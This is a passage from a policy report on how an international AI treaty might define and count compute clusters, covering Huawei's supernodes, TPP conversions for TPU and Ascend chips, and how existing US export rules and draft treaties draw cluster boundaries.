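If a declaration form asked only for "interconnect bandwidth", two officials could honestly report figures for the same chip that differ by a factor of four. The form has to specify whether the figure is per die or per chip, for one direction or both, and rated or measured.

Sources disagree about the speed of the machine's 6,912 optical transceivers. Patel and colleagues list them as 400-gigabit parts, and Tom's Hardware lists them as 800-gigabit parts. The lower rating fits better with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 2,800 gigabits per chip. SemiAnalysis counts 14 transceivers per chip, presumably seven at each end of its links, and seven at 400 gigabits make 2,800.

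### Pooled memory and processors

Each Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of fast memory, so the supernode has about 49,000 gigabytes, enough to hold 24 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Unlike TPUs, Ascend chips can read each other's memory as well as write to it, and they can reach the ordinary memory attached to the CPUs in any server.

Huawei uses this CPU memory as a shared pool. When the system starts, each participating server registers part of its memory with the network and with a central controller. An index assigns every block of data to a server. A chip that needs a block looks up its location in the index, and the switches carry the request directly to the memory that holds it, without involving that server's CPU. The controller separates customers' data in software by giving each customer its own namespace.

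Zuo and colleagues illustrate the benefit with eight copies of a 671-billion-parameter model running at once, each taking up 671 gigabytes. If each server group keeps its own stored version, the groups need eight times that much CPU memory. With the pool, they need one stored version, and all eight can load from it in about five seconds. The figures are illustrative, but the saving follows directly from sharing. A model in the pool is split across many servers, so inspectors could not learn what the machine was running by examining one of them.

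Software can combine the processors freely too. In the same paper, one group of 160 Ascend chips, the equivalent of 20 servers, generates the text for a single running copy of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. The paper sums up the principle as "everything can be pooled, treated equally, and combined freely". It also proposes future supernodes with separate servers for CPUs and for Ascend chips, so that an operator could buy each in the proportion it needs. A declaration that defined a host as eight AI chips plus their CPUs would fit CloudMatrix 384 but not these proposed supernodes.

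### Why Huawei uses more chips and more light

Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and it compensates by connecting more of them. Patel and colleagues compare the supernode with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack that connects 72 Blackwell chips. They estimate that an Ascend 910C has about a third of a Blackwell's performance, but the supernode has more than five times as many chips. In the figures that Tom's Hardware reproduces, an Ascend 910C performs 780 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and a Blackwell performs 2,500 trillion. The totals are about 300,000 trillion for the supernode and 180,000 trillion for the Nvidia rack. The supernode also has 3.6 times as much fast memory.

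In the reproduced table, the Huawei machine draws 559 kilowatts, 3.9 times the Nvidia rack's 145, and uses 2.3 times as much power per operation. The SemiAnalysis article gives slightly different ratios, 4.1 and 2.5. All of these figures come from SemiAnalysis estimates of peak performance and total power, and Huawei's engineers report neither power figure in their paper.

SemiAnalysis argues that the trade makes sense in China, where electricity is plentiful and advanced chips are scarce because of export controls and the limits of domestic factories. Computer Weekly's *Huawei unveils interconnects to address large scale AI infrastructure bottlenecks* reports that Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September 2025 that the company wanted to meet demand for computing with the manufacturing processes "practically" available to mainland China.

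Huawei puts 32 Ascend chips in a rack, so 384 of them fill a row of racks. It connects them with optical links because copper can't easily carry such fast signals that far. Nvidia faced the same problem in 2022 with a design that would have connected 256 H100s. Patel and colleagues write that Nvidia dropped the product because the optical parts and the second layer of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei had fewer alternatives and accepted these drawbacks.

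Larger supernodes also have commercial advantages that would remain even if Huawei gained access to better chips. Zuo and colleagues used records of real jobs to simulate how fully an operator could use supernodes of different sizes. When jobs needed about ten closely connected chips on average, the operator could use over 94 per cent of a 384-chip supernode, but less than 91 per cent of a 224-chip one. The network cost per chip stayed the same as supernodes grew, as long as every switch port was in use.

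It is less certain how well the approach works for training the most advanced models. In *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, leonliao defends the strategy as serious but calls it costly, difficult and unproven at the frontier.

### A mesh that could fill a data centre

CloudMatrix 384 sends all its traffic between servers through switches, and the cost of such a design rises quickly with size. To limit that cost, Huawei designed UB-Mesh, which connects most chips directly to each other and reserves switches for longer distances. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bases the design on an analysis of training traffic. In a two-trillion-parameter Huawei model, about 97 per cent of the data moved between chips that were each working on parts of the same layer or the same text. Only 1.3 per cent came from copies of the model pooling their corrections. Huawei can therefore put most of the bandwidth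 between nearby chips.

The design builds up in steps:

- Eight chips on a board each have a direct link to the other seven.
- Eight boards fill a rack, and direct links also connect chips across the boards, which makes 64 chips.
- Four racks in a row connect directly to one another, as do the four in each column. This block of 16 racks, or 1,024 chips, is a UB-Mesh-Pod.
- Large switches connect the racks of several pods into a SuperPod of up to about 8,000 chips.
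- The data-centre network connects SuperPods, up to 100,000 chips or more.

Huawei chose four racks in each direction because that is about as far as powered copper cables reach. Huawei estimates that about 94 per cent of the cables in the design are copper and 6 per cent optical.

The engineers could have continued the direct links beyond 1,024 chips, but they used switches at that level so that cloud managers can divide a SuperPod among customers and give each part full bandwidth. A SuperPod's configured size can therefore also differ from its attainable size.

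Each rack also has a 65th chip as a spare. If one of the 64 fails, the management system activates the spare and redirects the failed chip's traffic to it through a switch. A SuperPod of 128 such racks would have 8,192 working chips and 128 spares, so a declaration could list 8,192 or 8,320. An inspector who found 65 chips in a rack declared as 64 would need to know about the spare.

Liao and colleagues report that UB-Mesh needs 98 per cent fewer large switches and 93 per cent fewer optical modules than a fully switched network, and that training runs within 7 per cent of that network's speed. Huawei's engineers obtained these results mostly from a simulator they had calibrated against prototype hardware, and they compared the mesh with a deliberately generous alternative.

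Heng Liao presented the design at Hot Chips 2025, a conference on processor design. According to ServeTheHome's *Huawei Presents UB-Mesh Interconnect for Large AI SuperNodes at Hot Chips 2025* (2025), Huawei wants a mesh that can grow to perhaps a million processors, so that one supernode could be as large as a data centre. Such a machine would be hard to keep reliable, because optical links have error rates 100 to 1,000 times higher than electrical ones and, with so many servers, one is always about to fail. Huawei's proposals include resending data over a different light path and keeping whole racks in reserve. The talk described an architecture, and Huawei has not announced a supernode of a million chips.

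### What Huawei has sold and what it has announced

Huawei sells the 384-chip machine as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. Developing Telecoms' *Huawei launches open-access SuperPoD architecture and products* (2025) reported in September that the company had shipped over 300 of them to more than 20 customers that year. A year later, Huawei claimed that more than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes were in use, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If all of them were full-size, they would contain about 384,000 chips. No outside body has confirmed the count, and a registry like the one Koopmanschap and Barten describe would be one way to check it.

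The next machine, the Atlas 950, can have up to 8,192 chips. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* describes 128 racks of 64 chips each and 32 communication racks, on about 1,000 square metres of floor. Each chip has 2 terabytes a second of connection bandwidth, counting both directions, which is about two and a half times the Ascend 910C's.

Its status in December 2026 is harder to establish. At its annual conference in September, Huawei said the Ascend 950 supernode had entered large-scale commercial use. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the machine Huawei had shown in July had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the maximum, and that outsiders could not tell which size customers were using. Huawei also said it could not make enough chips to meet domestic demand. Its roadmap schedules the 950DT, the training version, for the fourth quarter of 2026, and the company expects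 Chinese developers to start training on it in 2027.

Huawei Cloud scheduled its Ascend 950 cluster service to launch on 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reported that the overseas service opened on schedule. A foreign developer can therefore use an Ascend cluster without owning a chip, which matters for any rule that determines who must declare a cluster.

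Huawei announced the Atlas 960, with up to 15,488 chips, in September 2025, and presented an Ascend 960 supernode a year later. Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) describes it as the first supernode with near-packaged optics, which convert between electrical signals and light close to the processor. Huawei now plans to release the first Ascend 960 chip in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than previously planned, followed by the Ascend 970 in 2028 and the Ascend 980 in 2029.

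| Supernode | Maximum AI chips | Compute racks and switch racks | AI chips per compute rack | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 / Atlas 900 A3 | 384 | 12 and 4 | 32 | More than 1,000 in use, according to Huawei |
| Atlas 950 | 8,192 | 128 and 32 | 64 | In commercial use, according to Huawei; the one on show in July had 1,024 chips |
| Atlas 960 | 15,488 | 176 and 44 | 88 | Presented; first chip due in early 2027 |

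The Atlas 960 rack counts come from Huawei's 2025 announcement, as collected by leonliao, and may change before the product ships. Even so, the number of chips per rack has nearly tripled over three designs, which makes the rack as unreliable a unit for Huawei as it is for Google.

Product names are also an unreliable basis for a definition. Huawei sells the TaiShan 950 SuperPoD, which is built on its CPUs and which it describes as a supernode for general-purpose computing. A treaty that required states to list their "SuperPoDs" would therefore cover a machine for databases. Huawei calls the next tier above the SuperPoD a SuperCluster, which consists of 64 Atlas 950s with more than 520,000 chips in total, according to Converge Digest.

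### Whether Huawei has published the protocol

Huawei has published specifications for Unified Bus, known in Chinese as Lingqu. In March 2025, Liao and colleagues wrote that the details were still to come. In August, Liao promised to release the protocol under something like a free licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei to open source its UB-Mesh data center scale interconnect soon* (2025). Huawei opened the version 2.0 specifications the following month, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. A revision, 2.0.1, followed on 30 May 2026, but the evidence for it is weaker. It comes from *Deep Dive into Huawei Lingqu 2.0.1 Supernode Specification*, a post by Architects' Tech Alliance on a site that republishes technical articles.

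Publishing the specification helps treaty drafters, because they can refer to a document that both sides have read when they describe how the chips communicate. It also allows other firms to make compatible equipment, so over time Unified Bus may stop being a sign of Huawei hardware. But the specification only describes how devices communicate in general, so an inspector cannot learn from it how many devices a particular operator has connected, or what limits the operator's own control software sets.

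### Where the machine ends

Switch settings determine the boundary of a TPU machine inside a pod of fixed maximum size. That maximum little more than doubled between 2020 and 2026, while the maximum size of Huawei's supernodes grew more than twentyfold in a single generation.

An installed CloudMatrix 384 cannot be expanded because its switches have no free ports, but the Unified Bus protocol has no hard limit at that size. Huawei connects as few as four of its Atlas 350 cards through Unified Bus, and Forrester reports that version 2.0 can link more than 10,000 chips in one SuperPoD, with a million as the aim for future SuperClusters. Unified Bus can also run over ordinary Ethernet. Zuo and colleagues considered using Unified Bus between CloudMatrix supernodes too, but chose Ethernet with an existing protocol for compatibility with current software. UB-Mesh racks can reach the data-centre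 network through either Unified Bus switches or conventional network cards.

If a treaty defined a cluster as all the chips that Unified Bus connects, four cards in a server would count as a cluster, and two identical halls of Atlas 950s could count as one cluster or two depending on which option the operator had chosen to connect them. A definition based on bandwidth would avoid this problem, because the drop from 392 to 50 gigabytes a second at the edge of a CloudMatrix 384 exists whatever the protocol is called. The definition would still have to state how large a drop marks the edge, and Huawei's engineers are working to move that edge outwards.

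## Counting capacity so that TPUs and Ascend chips compare

A cluster of 9,216 Ironwood TPUs can do about three times as much arithmetic per second as a cluster of 9,216 Ascend 910Cs, so declared chip counts alone don't show their relative capacity. Total Processing Performance (TPP), the US export-control measure, puts both on one scale. The calculation is short, and the parties are more likely to disagree about its inputs.

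### From a chip list to one number

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. A draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book about superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do each second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what an AI chip does. Chip makers count this as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the FLOP/s figure on a specification sheet, in trillions. The bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. A chip that supports 8-bit numbers can usually process them twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so 2 × MacTOPS × bit length stays about the same whichever format the maker advertises.

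For a whole site, the steps are:

1. List the chip models and count the packages of each.
2. Find each model's peak rate in every number format it supports.
3. Multiply each rate by the length of its format in bits, and keep the largest product as the model's TPP.
4. Multiply each model's TPP by the number of packages, and add up the results.
5. Divide the total by 15,840, the TPP of one H100.

The H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 990 × 16 = 15,840. Step 5 gives the site's capacity in H100-equivalents.

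This constant has two published values. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) start from 989 trillion operations and get 15,824 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) uses 15,840. The difference is 0.1 per cent, or about 20 chips on a site of 20,000 H100-equivalents. A treaty can settle this by stating the value to use.

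### Ironwood and the Ascend 910C

Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy give Ironwood's peak as 4,614 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,614 × 8 = 36,912, or about 2.33 H100-equivalents. They also give 42.5 exaflops (42.5 million trillion operations a second) for a full pod, which is 9,216 times 4,614 trillion. This confirms that the 4,614 figure covers the whole package.

The Ascend 910C's capacity is harder to determine. SemiAnalysis estimated 780 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 12,480, or 0.79 H100-equivalents. Zuo and colleagues do not state a peak rate, but it can be calculated from their results. They report that each chip reads 6,688 tokens (word fragments) a second, or 4.45 tokens a second for every trillion operations a second of peak speed, so the peak must be about 1,503 trillion operations a second. They ran the model mostly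 on 8-bit numbers, which makes the TPP about 12,020. The same division for the H100 in their comparison gives 1,977 trillion, almost exactly twice its 16-bit rate, so the method appears sound.

*Ascend to Science* (2026), a paper on using Huawei's chips for scientific computing, lists 378.9 trillion 16-bit operations a second for each of the 910C's two dies. That makes 757.8 trillion for the package and a TPP of about 12,125. The three estimates differ by less than 4 per cent. Some of the difference may come from the chips themselves, because *Ascend to Science* counts 25 cores for matrix arithmetic on each die, while Zuo and colleagues count 24. Chip makers often switch off faulty cores and sell the chip as a lower grade, so Huawei may have shipped more than one version.

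The model name on a declaration matters more than these small differences. Zuo and colleagues call the chip "Ascend 910", and so does *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms with AI chips. *Ascend to Science* gives 256 trillion operations a second for the original 910A and 294.9 trillion for the 910B, which correspond to TPPs of 4,096 and 4,718. A declaration that lists only "Ascend 910" chips could be true and still leave their capacity uncertain by a factor of three. The form should require the full model designation, and the parties should agree on a TPP for each model in an annex.

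### Two sites with the same number of chips

In a hypothetical example of the conversion, Site G holds one Ironwood pod and Site H holds 24 CloudMatrix 384 supernodes. Each site has 9,216 AI chips.

| | Site G | Site H |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 9,216 Ironwood TPUs | 9,216 Ascend 910Cs |
| Arrangement | One pod | 24 supernodes |
| Racks | 144 | 288 with AI chips, 96 with switches |
| TPP per chip | 36,912 | 12,480 |
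| Total TPP | 340 million | 115 million |
| H100-equivalents | 21,500 | 7,300 |

The unrounded results are 21,476 and 7,261. With the lowest estimate for the 910C, Site H would have about 7,000 H100-equivalents.

If each site trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, using 16-bit numbers and reaching 40 per cent of peak speed, Site G would need about four and a half months and Site H a little over thirteen months. This assumes that Ironwood runs 16-bit work at half its 8-bit rate, as the H100 does.

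It also assumes that Site H can use all 24 supernodes on one run as efficiently as Site G uses its pod. The total is not evidence of this, because TPP does not measure the network. Site H would have the same total of 115 million if its supernodes were in 24 different cities, so the declaration still needs a separate rule on connection.

The US government already adds up TPP over large numbers of chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter that wants case-by-case review of its application to ship chips to China or Macau must supply evidence that their total TPP will be no more than half the total TPP it has shipped to American customers for the same product.

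### One package, two dies

Ironwood is the first TPU with two computing dies in one package, as the Ascend 910C has. Google counts the package as one chip. Huawei also counts packages when it says that CloudMatrix 384 has 384 chips, but its software assigns work to each die separately, so 160 chips ran as 320 processors in the tests by Zuo and colleagues. An official who copied the processor count from a software log would report twice as many chips as one who counted packages in the hall.

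Nvidia has twice changed how it counts GPUs. Its Blackwell chips have two dies in a package, and Nvidia counted each package as one GPU, so the GB200 NVL72 has 72 GPUs and 144 dies. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said this was a mistake. Nvidia then announced its next machine as the Vera Rubin NVL144, although it also had 72 packages. In January 2026 Nvidia presented the same machine as the Vera Rubin NVL72.

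The total is correct if the count and the rate are both per die or both per package. Site H has 9,216 packages at 12,480 TPP, or 18,432 dies at 6,240, and both give 115 million. An official who multiplies dies by the package rate would get 14,500 H100-equivalents for Site H, and one who multiplies packages by the die rate would get 3,600. These mistakes are easy to make with published sources, since *Ascend to Science* gives its figures per die and SemiAnalysis gives them per package.

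Packages are a better unit to count than dies because an inspector can see them on a circuit board, while counting dies means opening the package or trusting the maker's drawings. The declaration can list the number of dies per package in a separate column. The Bureau of Industry and Security already uses the package as a boundary when it measures a chip's links. Its "interconnect bandwidth" is the total across all of a chip's inputs and outputs, in both directions, excluding traffic to other chips in the same package. Declarations could use the same definition to avoid the fourfold spread in published link rates for the Ascend 910C.

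### Number formats

Google's figure of 42.5 exaflops for an Ironwood pod is for 8-bit operations. At SemiAnalysis's 16-bit rate, Site H would total 7.2 exaflops. Comparing these two figures directly would make Site G seem to have almost six times the capacity of Site H, but its TPP total is only about three times as high.

Choosing a longer format can also make a chip look weaker than it is. *Ascend to Science* lists 94.7 trillion operations a second per die on 32-bit numbers. That gives a TPP of about 6,060 for the package, half the 16-bit result, because the chip's matrix hardware is less efficient with long numbers. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) reports that the older 910A has no native 32-bit matrix hardware, so software has to approximate 32-bit results with 16-bit units. A party that chose its own format could therefore halve its declared capacity with a correct figure. Step 3 of the procedure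 prevents this by taking the largest product.

Sparse rates can double a chip's stated capacity. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and makers sometimes advertise the speed a chip reaches when half the numbers are zero. Nvidia's specification sheet for the H100 gives 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers under that assumption, twice the ordinary rate. The draft treaty's formula excludes these rates by specifying "non-sparse MacTOPS".

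The Ascend 910C has no hardware for 8-bit floating-point numbers and uses 8-bit integers instead. The annex should specify whether integer operations count towards a limit measured in FLOP. The choice matters little for this chip, because its 8-bit integer rate and its 16-bit rate give nearly the same TPP, but it would matter for a chip that was unusually fast on integers. Zuo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 kept nearly all its accuracy on 16 benchmarks when it ran mostly on 8-bit integers, which is a good reason to count them for running models, though training is more sensitive to rounding errors.

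A limit on a training run counts operations differently from TPP. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted defines FLOP as the number of operations performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts in full. If Site G trained entirely in 8-bit numbers at 40 per cent of peak, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 68 days, half the time calculated from its 21,500 H100-equivalents. Developers usually keep some steps in longer formats, so the run would take somewhere between those two times. An inspector who wants to know the largest run a site could have completed since the last visit should start from the fastest rate in any format, and should use TPP only to compare sites.

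### Peak speed and usable speed

TPP is based on a chip's peak speed, and real work runs slower. Zuo and colleagues measured an Ascend die at 65.4 per cent of its peak rate on the attention calculation, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. They compare this with 66.7 per cent for DeepSeek's software on an H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. On plain matrix multiplication with 8-bit integers, the Ascend die reached between 77.4 and 82.7 per cent of peak.

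On a complete task, processing prompts for DeepSeek-R1, the 910C handled 3.76 tokens a second for every trillion operations a second of peak speed, compared with 3.18 on an H100. Each H100 still processed more tokens, 6,288 a second against 5,655. On this evidence, Site H would count for about 18 per cent more if usable speed were the standard.

The evidence only weakly supports such an adjustment. Huawei's engineers produced the result with software they had tuned for their own machine, and they took the H100 figure from a separate project. They also tested a finished model, not a training run. A year of software work could change the ratio for either chip.

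Peak speed suits a declaration better than usable speed because it is a property of the hardware and does not change when the operator updates its programs. Usable speed depends on the operator's skill, and only the operator can measure it under normal conditions, so a party could lower its declared capacity by submitting a badly written test. Peak speed does overstate the capacity of chips with poor software, and a state that relied on such chips would have reason to ask for a discount. But the attention figures from Zuo and colleagues give little support for one, since both chips were near two-thirds of peak.

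### Memory as a second measure

TPP does not measure memory, so Nvidia's H200 and H100, which have the same computing rate, also have the same TPP. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 80 on the H100, and can read it about 40 per cent faster.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory, often limits its speed. *SGEMM-cube* divides an H100's 989 trillion operations a second by its memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second to get 295 operations per byte. A calculation that does fewer operations on each byte it fetches leaves the processor waiting for data. *SMC-AI* lists 3.2 terabytes a second for the Ascend 910C package, so the same division gives about 237 operations per byte. The 910C is slower than an H100 but has almost as much memory bandwidth, so it loses a smaller share of its speed on calculations limited by memory.

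Ironwood's memory bandwidth is 7.3 terabytes a second, according to Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy. Its memory size is given in binary units, and the published sizes for the other chips probably are too, so the table treats them all as binary. The table converts each site's capacity to H100 equivalents in three ways, each time dividing by the corresponding figure for an H100.

| Measure | H100 | Ironwood | Ascend 910C | Site G in H100s | Site H in H100s |
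|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,840 | 36,912 | 12,480 | 21,500 | 7,300 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 3.35 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 20,100 | 8,800 |
| Memory size, gigabytes | 80 | 192 | 128 | 22,100 | 14,700 |

Site G's count is 20,000 to 22,000 on every measure because Ironwood has roughly the same proportions as an H100. Site H's count doubles when memory size replaces TPP. A government that wanted Site H to look small would argue for TPP, and its rivals would argue for memory size.

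The case for using TPP as the main measure is fairly good for training. Zuo and colleagues describe training as usually limited by computation, whereas generating output with a trained model is often limited by memory bandwidth. Scher and colleagues likewise hold that memory matters less than operations per second, but they added memory to the revised draft of their agreement. The earlier draft measured a group of chips by computing capacity alone, with a registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. The revised draft also covers any group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s.

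MIRI explained the change in April 2026 by noting that an evader could spread thousands of chips over many small sites, each below the threshold, and train one model over ordinary internet connections. Older chips suit this plan because they have a lot of memory relative to their speed. Nvidia's A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and up to 80 gigabytes of memory, so 50 of them stay below the computing limit while holding 4,000 gigabytes in total. The memory limit allows only 16 A100s. It also cuts the maximum number of Ascend 910Cs from 20 to 10, but the maximum for Ironwood is six chips under either limit.

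MIRI built a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments on distributed training. In its simulations, the memory limit would nearly double an evader's costs and require five times as many sites. When MIRI announced these results, it had not yet published the full research, and nobody had tried distributed training at these scales. The exact multiples are therefore uncertain, but the A100 arithmetic does not depend on the simulator.

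The Bureau of Industry and Security uses memory bandwidth instead of memory size. Since January 2026, it has reviewed exports to China and Macau case by case only if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" (the bandwidth of the processor's working memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bureau names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as qualifying examples. An Ascend 910C would fall below both limits, and an Ironwood TPU would exceed both.

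The exporter must also state the chip's interconnect bandwidth, in-package memory and peak power draw, and an independent American laboratory tests samples to confirm the technical figures. The same five figures per chip model would suit a treaty annex. Combining them into a single index would require the parties to agree on how many gigabytes are worth one unit of TPP, which depends on what the chips are doing. It is simpler to compare sites by TPP and list memory size and bandwidth in separate columns.

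Those columns would still omit the CPU memory that Site H's chips share within each supernode. The bureau counts the bandwidth of such remote memory as either memory or interconnect bandwidth, but its capacity figure covers only memory inside the chip's package. The 1,280-gigabyte limit likewise refers to "accelerator memory". If the parties want to know how large a model Site H can hold, the form needs another line for the CPU memory that the AI chips can reach over the fast network.

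## What existing rules and drafts count as a cluster

Site G has 21,500 H100-equivalents and Site H has 7,300, but those totals assume that all the chips at a site belong together. A rule has to state which chips to count together. US officials and private drafters have written at least five definitions that do this, with very different results for these two sites. Neither site is a cluster under a 2023 presidential order, but a draft treaty would count eight chips from Site G as one.

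### One data centre and a fast network

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, came close to creating a cluster declaration. Any company that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report it to the federal government, with its location and total computing power. The order left the technical definition to the Commerce Department and supplied an interim one with three conditions, all of which had to hold:

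- The machines are "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- They are "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s".
- Together they have a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations a second for training AI.

"Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if a chain of other machines joins them, even without a direct link.

The Ironwood pod at Site G peaks at 4.25 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, less than half the threshold. The 9,216 Ascend 910Cs at Site H reach only about 1.4 × 10¹⁹, even with 8-bit integer operations, which the order expressly counted. A company that owned both sites would not have had to report either as a cluster.

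The order did not specify a number format, and for somewhat larger sites the format determines whether they count as a cluster. Three Ironwood pods in one data centre count if their speed is measured on 8-bit numbers, where they reach 1.28 × 10²⁰ operations a second, but not on 16-bit numbers, where they reach 0.64 × 10²⁰. The range is wider for Nvidia's chips. A company needs about 101,000 H100s to reach 10²⁰ on 16-bit numbers, 50,500 on 8-bit numbers, and 25,300 at Nvidia's 8-bit rate for data that is half zeros. The words "for training AI" might rule out formats too short to train with, but the order did not list acceptable ones.

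The network condition is also unclear for Google's hardware. An Ironwood chip has exactly 100 gigabits a second on the data-centre network, which is not "over 100", but a host would have 400 if four chips share it, as on TPU v4. The order referred to "machines", which could mean chips or hosts. This matters mainly between pods, because an Ironwood site needs at least three pods to reach the capacity threshold. Inside a pod, the fast network far exceeds 100 gigabits a second, although a lawyer might argue that it is not "data center networking".

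In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers US export controls, proposed a permanent version with quarterly reporting. The proposal kept the 10²⁰ threshold and the word "transitively". It raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. It also specified that capacity means the rate "without sparsity", which rules out the 25,300-chip figure for the H100. The 8-bit and 16-bit rates still gave different chip counts, because the proposal counted operations of any length.

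The proposal dropped the order's requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre. This brought runs like Google's training of Gemini 2.5, which used TPU v5p pods in several data centres, closer to the definition, but the proposal also raised the required network speed. Each v5p chip has 50 gigabits a second on the data-centre network, so a host with four chips has 200, which meets the order's speed condition but not the proposal's. Leaving capacity aside, the order would have split such a run by building and the proposal by link speed.

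BIS had not made the proposal final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What happened to an earlier limit on link speed

BIS had already tried a link-speed threshold for single chips. Its October 2022 rule required a licence to sell a chip to China if the chip had a computing rate of at least 4,800, on the measure that BIS later named TPP, and a total link speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" that speed, so a seller could not avoid it by slowing the links with a setting that the buyer could reverse.

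Nvidia's A100 only just met the threshold, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same processor with links of 400 gigabytes a second, and said that nobody could program the links to run faster. The H800 followed in 2023, with links of 400 gigabytes a second instead of the H100's 900. It was as fast as the H100 on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP was also 15,840.

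The limit therefore slowed the links as its wording required but did not achieve its purpose. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Its engineers had to program the chips at a very low level to use the slower links efficiently.

BIS dropped the link test a year after introducing it. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in effect from 17 November 2023, kept the 4,800 TPP threshold without any condition on links. It also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, so that a buyer could not get the same capacity from many small chips. The A800 and H800 now needed licences.

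Nvidia again cut the quantity that the rule measured, this time processing performance instead of link speed. Its next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370, low enough to pass, but kept the H100's full link speed and had more memory. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20 as well, because of its memory and link speeds.

The risk that companies will design hardware to fall under a threshold is greater for a cluster definition. Nvidia fixed the A800's link speed at the factory and then sold the chip, whereas Google and Huawei choose their link speeds and run the machines themselves. A threshold of 300 gigabits a second per machine would therefore give them a number to design under. Drafters of the connection rule would need to determine whether a bandwidth threshold can be set low enough to resist this.

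### A volume of space

The same package of 2022 controls restricts supplies for any "supercomputer" in China. The export regulations define a supercomputer as a system with a "collective maximum theoretical compute capacity" of at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, "within a 41,600 ft³ or smaller envelope". A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. The definition has no network condition. The envelope is about 1,180 cubic metres, equivalent, according to a note to the definition, to 6,400 square feet (595 square metres) of floor under racks six and a half feet high. It can include empty floor between the racks.

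An Ascend 910C performs about 189 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so 1,056 of them reach 200 petaflops. Three of Site H's 24 supernodes have enough chips, and their 48 racks fit easily inside the envelope at any normal spacing. Site H therefore contains at least one supercomputer, and probably several, depending on where an official draws the envelope.

The answer for Site G is less certain. Its 144 racks could fit in the space, but the rate Google advertises for Ironwood is for 8-bit numbers. The pod would qualify if each chip managed 21.7 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, less than a two-hundredth of its 8-bit rate. The definition does not specify whether a 32-bit rate counts if software builds the 32-bit operations from 16-bit ones. BIS wrote it with scientific machines in mind, and those use long number formats, whereas chip makers increasingly build AI chips for short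 ones.

An inspector can check this definition with a tape measure and a parts list, and the operator cannot change the result by altering the switches. But the operator could avoid the definition by spreading the racks over more floor space. Huawei plans about 1,000 square metres for the 160 racks of an Atlas 950, or 6.25 square metres per rack. At that density, a 595-square-metre area of Site H would hold about 95 racks and more than 400 petaflops. If each rack had a little over twice as much floor space, every such area would fall below 200 petaflops, and the site would contain no supercomputer under this definition despite its total of 1,750 petaflops. The extra building space and fibre would cost money, but the links between Huawei's racks are already optical and can cover the distance.

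### Sixteen H100s

Counted in 8-bit numbers, the executive order's threshold was about 50,500 H100s. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website starts at more than 16. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,440 TPP. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are physically co-located.
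- The bandwidth between their separate hosts adds up to more than 25 gigabits a second.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

Meeting one condition is enough, so an operator can't easily avoid the definition by changing the network. Site G is about 1,340 times the threshold and Site H about 450 times, and both count because of co-location alone, however the operator has set the switches. The draft's examples include CloudMatrix 384, which has about 300 H100-equivalents, and three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. Two such servers have exactly 16 H100s and fall just outside the definition.

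One Ironwood board, with four chips, has 9.3 H100-equivalents, which is below the threshold. Two boards have 18.6, which is above it. To keep Site G's pod entirely below the threshold without taking boards apart, its owner would have to put each board in a separate place, 2,304 in all, with very slow links between them and no joint work.

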